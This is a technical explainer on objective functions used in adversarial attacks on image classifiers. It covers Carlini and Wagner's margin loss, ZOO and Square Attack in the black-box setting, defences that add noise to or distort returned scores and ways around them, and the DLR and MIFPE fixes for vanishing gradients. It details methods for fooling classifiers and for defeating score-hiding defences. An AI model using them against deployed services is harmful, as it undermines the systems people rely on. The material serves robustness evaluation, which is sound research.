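Carlini and Wagner left non-targeted attacks out of their study because they considered them a more efficient but often less accurate alternative to running a targeted attack for every target class and keeping the closest result. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives the non-targeted formula for a black-box attack, using log-probabilities instead of logits. By the identity above, this is the same function as the logit version.

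The program *l0 attack*, from Carlini's published code, contains both versions. The targeted branch computes the competitor's score minus the target's, and the untargeted branch computes the true class's score minus the competitor's. A comment describes the untargeted branch as making the true class "least likely", which is misleading because the formula reaches its minimum as soon as any one class scores 0.01 higher than the true class.

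The program also has to exclude the true class from the maximum, so it sets that class's entry to zero and then subtracts 10,000. Without the subtraction, the zero would be the maximum whenever all the other logits were negative.

Another program, *l2 attack*, implements the non-targeted hinge as max(0, z_y − max z_i + κ). This is the formula above plus the constant κ, so its gradient is the same.

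### What the hinge does

The hinge matters most when the attacker is looking for the smallest successful change. Suppose an image has a margin of 2, and that moving it a distance d in the best direction lowers the margin to 2 − 4d. The label changes at d = 0.5. The attacker minimises d² + c · f, with the squared distance that Carlini and Wagner used in their L2 attack. The results depend on c and on the hinge:

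| Objective f | c | Distance d | Margin reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin with hinge, κ = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 (label still correct) |
| Margin with hinge, κ = 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 (at the boundary) |
| Margin with hinge, κ = 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Margin without hinge | 1 | 2 | −6 |

Without the hinge, the attacker keeps increasing the distance to lower the margin after the label has changed, and the final perturbation is four times as large as necessary. With κ = 0, f is constant from the boundary onwards, so going further only increases the distance term. The result lies exactly on the boundary, so practical versions include a small offset, such as the 0.01 in Carlini's code.

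Under a fixed budget, the objective has no distance term, so overshooting within the budget is not penalized. When the margin reaches −κ, the gradient of f becomes zero and the attack stops changing the image, which does not matter if the evaluator only counts errors.

Cai and colleagues list as an advantage of this loss that its sign shows whether the attack succeeded. This holds only when κ is above zero. When κ = 0, the loss is never negative, and a successful attack gives a loss of zero.

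### Larger values of κ

When κ is above zero, the attacker continues until the logit of the most probable other class exceeds that of the true class by κ, which makes the other class exp(κ) times as probable. At κ = 20, that factor is almost 500 million.

Fooling the network under attack does not require such a lead, but the lead helps when the same image must also fool another network. The second network's boundaries are in slightly different places, so an image that only just crosses the first network's boundary may not cross the second's. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, made adversarial examples on one and tested them on the other, with κ from 0 to 40. The share that also fooled the second network rose roughly linearly up to κ = 20, where it was close to 100%.

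They then repeated the test with a second network that used defensive distillation, which trains one network on another's softened probabilities. Nearly all the images transferred to this network only at κ = 40. The result helped to show that the defence gave little protection, since an attacker could fool the network without using its gradients.

Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, found a similar link for targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers. They made adversarial images using a ResNet-50 and tested them on a VGG-16. When they minimised the target's cross-entropy, its margin over the other classes stopped growing after a few iterations, because its probability was already close to 1 and the gradient had almost vanished. When they maximised the target's logit instead, the margin kept growing, and the images fooled the VGG-16 much more often.

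A non-targeted attack that maximises cross-entropy does not stall in the same way, because its gradient contains the factor 1 − p_y, which approaches 1 as the true class loses probability. The attack therefore keeps increasing the loss after the image is misclassified.

Someone measuring one classifier with access to its gradients would naturally set κ to 0 or slightly above. A larger κ would overestimate the size of the smallest successful change, as it did in the example with κ = 2.

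### How to differentiate a maximum

To differentiate the margin despite its maximum, the software finds the competing class with the highest logit at the current image and takes the gradient of z_y minus that logit. At logits of (5, 3, 1) for cat, dog and truck, the attack lowers the cat logit and raises the dog logit, while the truck logit has no effect on the gradient. The software finds the highest competing logit again after each step.

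When the strongest competitor changes from dog to truck, their logits are equal, so the margin's value doesn't jump. Its gradient does, because the gradient of truck's logit replaces that of dog's. Ding and colleagues found these gradients unstable when training networks with the margin, so they switched to the smooth version. They also objected that the margin ignores information in the other logits.

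These jumps are less of a problem for an attacker. Zhang and colleagues point out that common parts of neural networks already produce similar jumps, including the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Their attack uses the non-targeted margin as a constraint while it looks for the smallest change, and they prove that it converges even if the gradient jumps. The proof needs several further assumptions and covers only the neighbourhood of a single best solution, so it does not show that the attack finds that neighbourhood.

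A non-targeted attacker does not lose progress when the strongest competitor changes, because the margin is the smallest of the gaps between the true class and each of the others. If a step reduces the gap to the current competitor, the new margin is at most that reduced gap, whichever class is now closest. Suppose the logits are 4 for the true class, 3 for dog and 2.9 for truck, so the margin is 1. A step aimed at dog raises dog by 0.3 but also raises truck by 0.6. Truck is now the strongest competitor at 3.5, and the margin is 0.5, which is lower than the 0.7 gap to dog.

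A targeted attacker has no such assurance, because the target must overtake the largest of the other logits. Suppose the logits are 3 for cat, 2.9 for dog and 1 for truck, and truck is the target, so it trails by 2. A step that lowers cat by 0.4 may raise dog by 0.3, which leaves truck trailing dog by 2.2. The next step may then lower dog and raise cat. Andriushchenko and colleagues suspected that this kind of cancellation slowed their targeted attack with a margin loss. This difference between targeted and non-targeted attacks also helps to explain why Tariolle and Yger gained nothing by fixing the competitor in a non-targeted attack that already used the margin.

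Exact ties, as in Robey and colleagues' three-class example, are a special case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses the margin on the same classifier and finds the successful change, (0.57, 0.57), that maximising cross-entropy did not find. This change and its mirror image, (−0.57, 0.57), both give a margin of −0.13, compared with +0.20 for the change that maximises cross-entropy.

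Whether a gradient method finds either solution depends on how the software handles the tie. If it picks one of the tied classes, the first step goes diagonally towards a wrong label. If it averages their gradients, their x₁ components cancel and the attack fails as it does with cross-entropy. A random starting point almost always breaks the tie and removes the problem.

A more common weakness is that the other class with the highest logit may not be the easiest to reach. Suppose cat's logit is 2 above dog's and 4 above truck's, and a one-unit change to the image can reduce the gap to dog by at most 1 and the gap to truck by up to 4. Truck is then one unit away and dog is two, but an attacker using the margin moves towards dog. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the shortest step to each class and take the shortest of these. The estimate is only as accurate as a linear approximation of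 the network, and it requires a gradient for every class considered.

### Carlini and Wagner's comparison of seven objectives

The best-known evidence for the logit margin is Carlini and Wagner's 2016 comparison. They ran targeted attacks on 1,000 random cases from MNIST, looking for the smallest change under the L2 norm. For each case they tried 20 values of the weight c and ran up to 10,000 steps of Adam, a form of gradient descent, at each value.

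They also compared ways of keeping the pixels within the allowed range. One was a change of variables, which expresses each pixel through a function whose output is always valid. Another was to clip invalid pixels after each step. With a randomly chosen wrong class as the target, the seven objectives gave these results:

| Objective | Change of variables: mean change | Success | Clipping: mean change | Success |
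|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1: cross-entropy for the target | 4.35 | 100% | 4.11 | 100% |
| f2: probability margin | 3.22 | 44% | 15.06 | 74% |
| f3: smoothed probability margin | 3.47 | 44% | 15.84 | 74% |
| f4: shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% | 7.60 | 71% |
| f5: logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% | 3.47 | 100% |
| f6: logit margin | 3.47 | 100% | 3.41 | 100% |
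| f7: smoothed logit margin | 3.53 | 100% | 3.43 | 100% |

The means cover only successful attacks, which makes the probability margin look better than it was. Its mean change of 3.22 is the lowest in that column, but this excludes the 56% of cases in which the attack failed, which were probably the harder ones. With clipping, the attack succeeded more often, and its mean change rose to more than four times that of the logit margin. Carlini and Wagner chose f6 for their attacks and report that the objectives ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10.

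They call cross-entropy the worst performer of the seven, and it did make the largest changes among the objectives that always succeeded. But f2, f3 and f4 failed in 26% to 56% of cases, which would be a more serious fault for an evaluator.

The largest difference in the table is between objectives that use raw probabilities and objectives that use logits or logarithms. The logit margin's advantage over f5, which uses the logarithm of a single probability, was only 2% to 3%. It is unclear why f1 did so much worse than f5, since both are logarithmic functions of the target's probability and the printed formulas for both appear to contain errors.

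### Why no single weight suited two of the objectives

Carlini and Wagner attribute the poor results of f1 and f4 to the difficulty of finding one weight c that suits every stage of the search. They found that the target class's logit changed almost linearly along straight lines from original images to adversarial ones. The class's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and steep near the boundary.

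Near the original image, the average gradient of f4 was about one millionth, so the attacker needs a constant c of about a million to outweigh the distance penalty and move the image. At the nearest adversarial example, the gradient was about one half. The same c is then hundreds of thousands of times larger than necessary, so the attacker almost ignores distance and moves in whichever direction improves the objective fastest. When Carlini and Wagner tried constants from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average value for f4 was 10⁶.

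The logit margin avoids the problem because logits change almost linearly. Its gradient stays roughly the same size from the original image to the boundary, so one value of c can work throughout.

This argument clearly applies to f4, which uses the target's probability directly. It is harder to apply to a targeted cross-entropy loss, −log p_t, because the gradient contains the factor 1 − p_t, which is close to 1 at the start, when the target is improbable. In a non-targeted attack the factor is 1 − p_y, which is tiny when the classifier is confident in y, so the argument applies better to non-targeted cross-entropy than to the targeted version that Carlini and Wagner tested.

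The ranking itself is less certain to carry over. The networks were small and undefended, and a randomly chosen target class usually starts with a probability close to zero, lower than that of the most probable other class in a non-targeted attack. Later attackers have used the probability margin successfully, so its 44% success rate was probably due to the optimiser and the choice of targets as well as the formula.

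## Computing the objective when only the classifier's scores are visible

Many classifiers run as online services that return probabilities but no logits or gradients. An attacker can still compute the margin, because differences between log-probabilities equal differences between logits, but has to estimate the gradient. ZOO, the 2017 attack that Chen and colleagues based on Carlini and Wagner's method, does this using only the returned probabilities.

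### Estimating the gradient from pairs of queries

ZOO's non-targeted objective is the margin with a hinge, computed from log-probabilities:

f(x) = max(log p_y − max_{i ≠ y} log p_i, −κ)

To estimate how f changes with pixel value j, the attacker queries the classifier twice, once with that value raised by a small amount h and once with it lowered by h:

g_j = (f(x + h·e_j) − f(x − h·e_j)) / 2h

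Here e_j stands for a change to pixel value j alone. Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. If the margin is 1.99997 with the pixel raised and 2.00003 with it lowered, the estimated slope is −0.00006 / 0.0002 = −0.3, so the attacker raises the pixel.

A smaller h reduces the error from using a finite step, which shrinks with h², but it also magnifies any inaccuracy in the returned scores, because the difference is divided by 2h. With h = 0.0001, if each of the two margins is off by 0.001, the slope can be off by 10.

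The main drawback is the number of queries. The ImageNet classifier Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values. At two queries per value, one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, whereas a white-box attacker gets it from one forward and one backward pass. ZOO instead picks 128 pixel values at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries, updates them and picks again. For large images, it can also optimise a small perturbation, such as 32 by 32 pixels, and enlarge it to fit the image.

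### Why ZOO needs the logarithm

Chen and colleagues say the logarithm is essential to their attack because a trained classifier often gives one class nearly all the probability. They publish no comparison without the logarithm, but a calculation supports their claim.

Suppose the logits for cat, dog and truck are (15, 3, 1), so that the probability of cat is 0.999993 and that of dog is 0.000006. Raising the dog logit by 0.01 has these effects:

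| Objective | Before | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, log p_y − log p_i | 12 | −0.01 |
| Probability margin, p_y − p_i | 0.999987 | −0.0000001 |

The probability margin changes about 80,000 times less than the margin does. ZOO's trial steps are also so small that they usually change the logits by much less than 0.01. If a pair of trial steps changes the dog logit by 0.0002, the margin changes by 0.0002, which is easy to measure, but the probability margin changes by only about 0.0000000025. In the single-precision format that most networks use, numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so both queries would probably give the same probability margin, and the estimated slope would be zero.

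Higher precision would solve only part of the problem, because with a slope 80,000 times smaller, ZOO's distance penalty would stop the attack almost immediately unless the weight c were 80,000 times larger.

### ZOO's results

Chen and colleagues compared non-targeted ZOO with Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack on undefended networks. They used 200 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 150 from ImageNet. The mean change is the Euclidean length of the perturbation:

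| Dataset | White-box: success | White-box: mean change | ZOO: success | ZOO: mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 1.48 | 100% | 1.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.180 | 100% | 0.200 |
| ImageNet | 100% | 0.373 | 88.9% | 1.199 |

On the small images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, ZOO nearly matched an attack with full access to the classifier. The usual black-box method at the time was to train a substitute network, attack it, and try the resulting images on the real one. That method succeeded on at most 41% of the MNIST images and 76% of the CIFAR-10 images.

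The ImageNet result is weaker, partly because Chen and colleagues limited the attack to save time. They stopped after 1,500 iterations (up to 384,000 queries, or about 20 minutes per image), searched only 32-by-32 perturbations and fixed c at 10. The gap between this attack and the white-box attack is therefore due more to the time and queries needed to estimate gradients than to any fault in the objective.

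Later attackers reduced this cost by estimating the slope along a random direction that changes all the pixels at once. Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, kept ZOO's log-probability objective but used the estimate

g = b · (f(x + βu) − f(x)) / β · u

where u is a random direction of length 1, β is a small step and b is a scaling factor. If f rises along u, the attacker moves the other way. One estimate gives only a rough direction, but it takes two queries however large the image is. In targeted attacks on 50 ImageNet images, ZOO needed 2.2 million queries on average for its first success and AutoZOOM about 14,000. AutoZOOM's first successful images had changed about three times as much, so some of the saving came at the expense of image quality.

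### Using the margin to accept or reject changes

An attacker can also do without a gradient estimate. In Square Attack, Andriushchenko and colleagues use the margin only to compare two images:

1. Add vertical stripes to the image, with each colour value changed by +ε or −ε.
2. Pick a random square and set the change in each colour channel to +ε or −ε throughout the square.
3. Query the classifier and compute the margin.
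4. Keep the new image if its margin is lower than the lowest so far, and otherwise discard it.
5. Stop if the label is wrong, and otherwise return to step 2, using smaller squares as the attack goes on.

Each trial takes one query. On Inception-v3, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack failed on 0.3% of images and took 197 queries on average when it succeeded. ZOO uses far more queries, although the two attacks' figures are not directly comparable because ZOO minimises Euclidean distance instead of working within an L∞ budget.

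The method is also useful to an evaluator who has gradients, because it still works when those gradients are misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an MNIST classifier trained to resist L∞ changes, using an L2 budget of 2. PGD with 100 restarts gave a robust accuracy of 59.8%, while one run of Square Attack gave 16.7%.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) defines the objective of a score-based attack as the highest probability minus the second-highest. This equals the probability margin while the label is correct. Once the label is wrong, the difference becomes positive again, so an attacker who kept minimising it would move back towards the boundary. The attacker therefore has to check the label separately and stop once it is wrong.

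### When a monotone transformation matters

Applying a monotone (order-preserving) transformation, such as the logarithm, to the finished objective does not affect Square Attack. For example, an attacker could minimise the ratio p_y / p_i for the strongest competitor i instead of the margin, which is the logarithm of that ratio. The ratio falls whenever the margin does, so the attacker keeps exactly the same changes.

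The estimated gradient does change, because the ratio is the exponential of the margin. By the chain rule, the ratio's slope is the margin's slope multiplied by the ratio. At a margin of 12 the ratio is about 163,000, so a slope of −0.3 becomes about −49,000. At the boundary the ratio is 1, so the slope stays at −0.3. PGD under the L∞ norm would still take the same steps, but ZOO would have the problem that Carlini and Wagner found with raw probabilities, since no single c suits a slope that changes so much.

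Transforming each class's score before subtracting is a different matter. Tu and colleagues allow any monotone transformation of the individual scores, on the grounds that it preserves the ranking of the classes. It also preserves the sign of the margin, but it can change which of two images has the lower margin:

| | Cat (true class) | Dog | Truck | Probability margin | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
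| Image C | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Image D | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

An attacker at image C would accept D under the probability margin but reject it under the margin, so the two objectives can lead to different results even in a random search.

### Incomplete scores

A service may return less than the full list of probabilities. For the cat image with logits (5, 3, 1) and a margin of 2, the attacker could still learn the following:

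| What the service returns | Output | What the attacker learns about the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Top two classes with probabilities | Cat 0.867, dog 0.117 | It is 2 |
| All probabilities, to one decimal place | 0.9, 0.1, 0.0 | It is between 1.73 and 2.94 |
| Top class with its probability | Cat 0.867 | It is between 1.87 and 2.57 |
| Top two labels | Cat, dog | It is positive, and dog is the strongest competitor |
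| Top label | Cat | It is positive |

A non-targeted attacker can still use the margin when the classifier reveals only its top two classes. While the predicted label is correct, the true class comes first and its strongest competitor second, so the output contains both terms of the margin. Rescaling the two probabilities to add up to 1 makes no difference, because their ratio stays the same. A targeted attacker is worse off, since the target class may not be in the top two.

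If the classifier returns only the top class's probability, the attacker can calculate that class's log-odds but can only bound the margin. The range of possible margins is narrow with three classes but wide with 1,000. The attacker can still minimise p_y, at the risk of class drift. Tariolle and Yger suggest their switch to a fixed competitor for any attack with access to a class ranking, because the attacker can choose the competitor without knowing its probability. However, SimBA and Square Attack need that probability after the switch to measure progress.

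Rounding hinders the attack most when the classifier is confident. To four decimal places, the probabilities for logits (15, 3, 1) are 1.0000, 0.0000 and 0.0000. Chen and colleagues define log 0 as minus infinity, which makes the margin infinite for both this image and its neighbours, so the attacker can't estimate a slope by subtracting one from another. Replacing the zeros with a tiny constant makes the margin finite, but it still doesn't change from one query to the next. The attacker learns only that the true margin is above 9.9. Larger trial changes are more likely to alter the visible digits. This favours Square Attack, which can change a pixel by twice the budget, over ZOO, which uses steps of 0.0001.

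### Noisy scores

Some defences falsify the scores but leave the label unchanged. This makes errors harder to find, but it doesn't change which images the classifier gets wrong, so its true robust accuracy stays the same. An evaluator with access to the network should compute the margin from the logits before the defence alters them.

In *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019), Khan, Khan and colleagues added random noise to each probability the classifier returned. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 was enough to stop ZOO, even when the attacker averaged the results of up to 100 queries.

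So little noise is enough because the finite-difference formula divides the error in the margins by 0.0002. For logits (5, 3, 1), noise of this size typically shifts each computed margin by about 0.009. The difference between two margins is then off by about 0.012, which makes the slope off by about 61. Averaging n repetitions of each query divides the error by √n, so 100 repetitions still leave an error of about 6. If the true slope is around 1, the attacker needs about 3,700 repetitions of each query to make the error as small as the slope. It is also better to average the probabilities before taking logarithms, because the logarithm of a noisy number is too low on average.

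The noise did not make the classifier itself more robust. A white-box attacker in the same study overcame it by averaging a few samples. The noise was also less effective against an attack that estimates slopes along random directions, which still succeeded on 73 of 100 ImageNet images at a noise variance of 0.0001.

### Randomly scaled scores

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the logits by a new random factor at each query. With factors between 0.5 and 10, a true margin of 2 can appear as anything from 1 to 20. The scaling preserves the margin's sign and the ranking of the classes, but it makes comparisons between images unreliable. If Square Attack draws a small factor early, it records a low margin that later images rarely beat, even when they are closer to the boundary.

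On a CIFAR-10 classifier, Square Attack's success rate fell from 100% to 60% with factors up to 10, and to 43% with factors up to 1,000. An evaluator who relied on this attack would conclude that the classifier withstood it on 40% or 57% of the images, although every adversarial example still existed. In a separate test with fewer iterations, averaging ten queries raised the success rate from 40% to 55% with factors up to 10, and from 36% to 43% with factors up to 1,000.

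Instead of averaging, an attacker can divide one gap between logits by another from the same query. This cancels the random factor, which multiplies every gap in the query equally. The DLR loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the attacker receives the scaled logits, so the DLR loss would have the same values as without the defence, apart from rounding. Square Attack with this loss would therefore succeed as often as it does on the undefended classifier.

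### Deliberately misleading scores

Other defences don't use randomness, so averaging doesn't help against them. An earlier defence, AAA, reports a margin that rises over some ranges where the true margin falls, so the attacker rejects some changes that lower the true margin. Dashtbani and colleagues countered AAA by switching between lowering and raising the reported margin whenever the attack stalled, which increased Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 46% to 81%.

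*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) reports the same weakness in AAA and presents a defence designed to resist this response. The defence divides the margin's range into intervals. Within each, the reported value jumps between a branch that rises with the true margin and one that falls. With the settings in the paper's illustration, where each interval has length 8, lowering the true margin from 2 to 1.2 raises the reported margin from 1.8 to 3.24. The attacker can't tell which branch a value came from. However, the reported margin stays in the same interval as the true one, so the attacker can still detect a change large enough to cross into another interval.

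Javeri and colleagues alter the probabilities so that the apparent gradient points away from the true one. They prove that when a random search tries a small step in a random direction, it wrongly accepts or rejects the step with probability at least about θ/180, where θ is the angle in degrees between the two gradients. Many of the angles they measured on ImageNet were near 50 degrees, which corresponds to 28% wrong decisions. Most decisions are still right when the angle is below 90 degrees, so the defence should slow a random search more than stop it. In their tests, Square Attack's success rate under the L∞ norm on CIFAR-10 fell from 99% to 31%, but they allowed only 1,000 queries per image, a tenth of the usual limit.

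### Labels only

If the service returns only a label, the attacker learns the sign of the margin but not its size. Small perturbations to a correctly classified image almost never alter the label, so neither ZOO nor Square Attack can measure whether a perturbation reduces the margin.

Attackers therefore usually start from a heavily altered image that the classifier already gets wrong, and move it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. A binary search along the line between the two images finds a point where the label changes, accurate to about a thousandth of the line's length after ten queries. The margin there is zero, so small random changes produce both right and wrong labels. Averaging the changes that produce a wrong label, and subtracting the average of the others, gives an estimate of the direction in which the margin falls fastest. This direction is opposite to the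 margin's gradient, whose size remains unknown. *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides label-only attacks into those that estimate a gradient and those that search at random near the boundary.

Label-only attacks minimise the distance from the original image and use the margin's sign only as a constraint. An evaluator can compare the final distance with the budget ε. These attacks need more queries; Dashtbani and colleagues put the number at thousands, compared with dozens for the best score-based attacks. But a defence that changes the scores and preserves the label does not affect them, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge of their own defence. An evaluator without access to the original logits can therefore use label-only attacks to check whether such a defence has merely hidden the classifier's errors.

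## Keeping the gradient usable when the classifier is very confident

An attacker with full access to a network can compute the gradient exactly, but that gradient can still be useless. When the classifier is very confident in the true class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes tiny, and the computer may round it to zero. The attack then stops changing the image, and the evaluator counts the image as robust.

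### How each objective weights the logits

By the chain rule, the gradient of an objective with respect to a pixel is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. The network determines the logits' gradients, so the choice of objective affects only the weights. For cross-entropy, the weights are

p_y − 1 for the true class, and p_i for every other class i

An attacker who minimises the margin moves against its gradient, so the weights on the logits are −1 for the true class, 1 for the strongest competitor and 0 for the rest. With logits of (5, 3, 1) for cat, dog and truck, where cat is the true class, the weights are (−0.133, 0.117, 0.016) for cross-entropy and (−1, 1, 0) for the margin, so both attacks lower the cat logit and raise the dog logit.

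Multiplying all the logits by 10 or 100 changes no label, but it changes cross-entropy's weights enormously:

| Logits | Cross-entropy, exact | Cross-entropy, 32-bit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1) | (−0.133, 0.117, 0.016) | (−0.133, 0.117, 0.016) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| (50, 30, 10) | (−2×10⁻⁹, 2×10⁻⁹, 4×10⁻¹⁸) | (0, 2×10⁻⁹, 4×10⁻¹⁸) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| (500, 300, 100) | (−10⁻⁸⁷, 10⁻⁸⁷, 10⁻¹⁷⁴) | (0, 0, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |

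In the second row, the cat's probability is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1, and its weight becomes 0. The dog's weight stays above 0 because the 32-bit format can represent much smaller numbers near 0 than differences near 1. Losing even one weight can make the attacker change a pixel in the wrong direction. If raising a pixel value raises the dog logit by 0.3 and the cat logit by 0.5, the attacker should lower that pixel, but with the cat's weight at 0, the attacker raises it.

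In the third row, dog's probability is also too small to represent, and the whole gradient is zero. In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (2023), Yu and Xu calculated that the gradient is zero once the gap Δ between the two highest logits exceeds about 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103.3 in 32-bit and 744.4 in 64-bit. An attacker using 16-bit arithmetic would therefore lose the entire gradient in the second row, where Δ is 20.

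### Small gradients and zero gradients

PGD under the L∞ norm uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so a small gradient does no harm. But the sign of 0 is 0, so a pixel whose entry is zero doesn't change. If every entry is zero, PGD can't leave its starting point, and it succeeds only if a random starting point is already misclassified.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a defence called neural level sets, which has very large logits. They divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 and ran 100 iterations of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 images each time. Without the division, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits made the result much more accurate without changing any of the classifier's labels.

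They also attacked this classifier in seven ways, using PGD with three step sizes, each with and without momentum, and APGD. With cross-entropy, robust accuracy was 78.94% in all seven cases, only slightly below the 81.30% on unaltered images. Better step sizes could not help because the cross-entropy gradient gave the attack no direction to follow. With the margin as the objective, APGD reduced robust accuracy to about 40%.

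The order of a program's calculations can also cause the problem. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that combined several networks. Its code squashed the networks' outputs into the range from 0 to 1, took logarithms, applied softmax and then took logarithms again for the loss, which made the gradients numerically unstable. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the squashing and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with the margin, accuracy under attack fell below 20%, compared with the 57% the designers had reported.

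Networks with no defence can have the same problem. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found that many images that survived an attack on such networks had a cross-entropy below 10⁻⁸. On one small CIFAR-10 network, PGD with a budget of 4/255 reduced robust accuracy to 6.26%. When they attacked the surviving images again, aiming for the second most probable class, it fell to 0.10%. They gave the original attack as many random starts as the two attacks had together, so the extra attempts don't explain the improvement.

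Large network weights are one cause of large logits. On another small network, Lee and Chandrakasan's correction lowered accuracy under a single-step attack by 8.7 points. When they trained the network with weight decay, which penalises large weights, the correction lowered accuracy by only 4.5 points. Two training methods could therefore appear to differ in robustness partly because one produces larger logits.

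### An attack that kept the gradient's size

A small gradient does matter if the attack uses its size. Tramèr and colleagues examined the published evaluation of a defence that tries to detect adversarial examples. At a budget of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% of the time with the margin loss. They called this gap "atypical", because success rates with the two losses usually differ by a few percentage points at most, and suspected a fault in the implementation.

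The code used the raw gradient instead of its sign. The cross-entropy gradient often had a length of 10⁻⁵ or less when the classifier was confident, but its length could reach 1 when the two most probable classes were nearly tied. With a fixed multiplier, a step near the original image could therefore be 100,000 times shorter than one near the decision boundary. The length of the margin's gradient usually varied by no more than a factor of ten, so one multiplier could suit the whole attack.

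The designers told Tramèr and colleagues that they had left out the sign deliberately. The comparison is still a poor guide to how much the margin loss improves standard PGD, because standard PGD would have taken full steps with either loss. It is better evidence that evaluators who see a large gap between results with the two losses should check the code and gradients before drawing conclusions about the classifier.

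### The DLR loss

Although the margin keeps its gradient when the logits grow, its value still depends on their scale. Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle hide its gradient too. They designed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR loss, to remove this dependence:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i ≠ y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the margin, and the minus sign makes this a loss that the attacker maximises. For the cat image, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. With logits ten times as large, it is −(50 − 30)/(50 − 10), which is also −0.5.

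The denominator is a difference between logits, so adding the same number to every logit also leaves the ratio unchanged. The denominator uses the third-highest logit because, with the second-highest, the loss would equal −1 for every correctly classified image and its gradient would be zero. The loss instead lies between −1 and 0 while the image is classified correctly, and is positive once it is misclassified.

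The loss therefore needs at least three classes. With two classes, no smooth replacement can have the same properties. If shifting both logits equally doesn't change the loss, the loss can depend only on the gap between them. If scaling them doesn't change it either, it can depend only on which logit is larger, so it has no useful gradient.

A constant denominator would not affect PGD's steps under the L∞ norm, so the DLR loss leads to different steps from the margin only because its denominator changes with the image. Write a for the margin and b for the denominator. While the label is correct, the weights are

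−(b − a)/b² for the true class, 1/b for the second-highest, and −a/b² for the third-highest

In the example, a is 2 and b is 4, so the weights are −0.125 for cat, 0.25 for dog and −0.125 for truck. The attacker raises dog but also lowers truck, which is not part of the margin. Croce and Hein intended the loss to favor images on which one competitor is close to the true class and clearly ahead of the next.

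Lowering the third class can waste part of the budget, because it doesn't bring the image closer to a wrong label. With logits of (5, 3, 2.9), the weights would be about (−0.02, 0.48, −0.45), so the attack would mostly raise dog and lower truck, and would barely lower cat.

### How the three losses compared

Croce and Hein tested the losses on 43 classifiers designed to resist L∞ changes. These are the average robust accuracies from 2020, where a lower figure means a stronger attack:

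| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, best fixed step overall | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

In the results for APGD, three of the 43 classifiers account for about three-quarters of the difference between cross-entropy and the margin. One is the classifier with neural level sets. Another was trained with a replacement for cross-entropy, and its robust accuracy was 85.6% when the attacker used cross-entropy and under 1% with the margin. On most of the others, robust accuracy under the two losses differed by a few points at most, as Gowal and colleagues had also found.

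The DLR loss's lead over the margin is even more concentrated. With APGD, it comes entirely from five CIFAR-10 classifiers, and on the other 38 the margin was stronger by about 0.6 points on average. On those five, PGD worked best with a step of twice the budget, which moves the image almost as erratically as a random search. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences make the loss hard to follow with ordinary gradient steps. The DLR loss was stronger than the margin on these classifiers by up to 27 points, but it isn't clear that this is because it is scale-invariant.

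On the classifier with the enormous logits, which is a more direct test of scale, the DLR loss did worse than the margin, with 44.5% against about 40%. Croce and Hein favour the DLR loss mainly because its failures were less severe. When they took each loss's best result on each classifier, the margin was up to 21 points worse than the DLR loss and never more than 5 points better. For L2 budgets, the three losses hardly differed.

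None of these losses can fix a gradient that the network's own structure makes useless. One defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the logits jump when the image changes slightly. Against it, APGD left robust accuracy at about 32% with each of the three losses. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, reduced it to 8% on 500 images with 10,000 queries and ten restarts.

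### Rescaling the logits before cross-entropy

Instead of replacing cross-entropy, an attacker can rescale the logits before computing it. Dividing by a fixed number helped in Croce and Hein's experiment, but the right number differs between classifiers and between images. Yu and Xu choose it afresh at every step, using the gap Δ between the two highest logits:

MIFPE loss = cross-entropy computed from the logits T · z / Δ

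The name stands for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors". T is a constant set to about 1, and the software treats Δ as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. For the cat image, Δ is 2 and the rescaled logits are (2.5, 1.5, 0.5). If the original logits were ten times as large, Δ would be 20 and the rescaled logits would be the same. In both cases the probabilities are (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), far from the values at which rounding erases the gradient.

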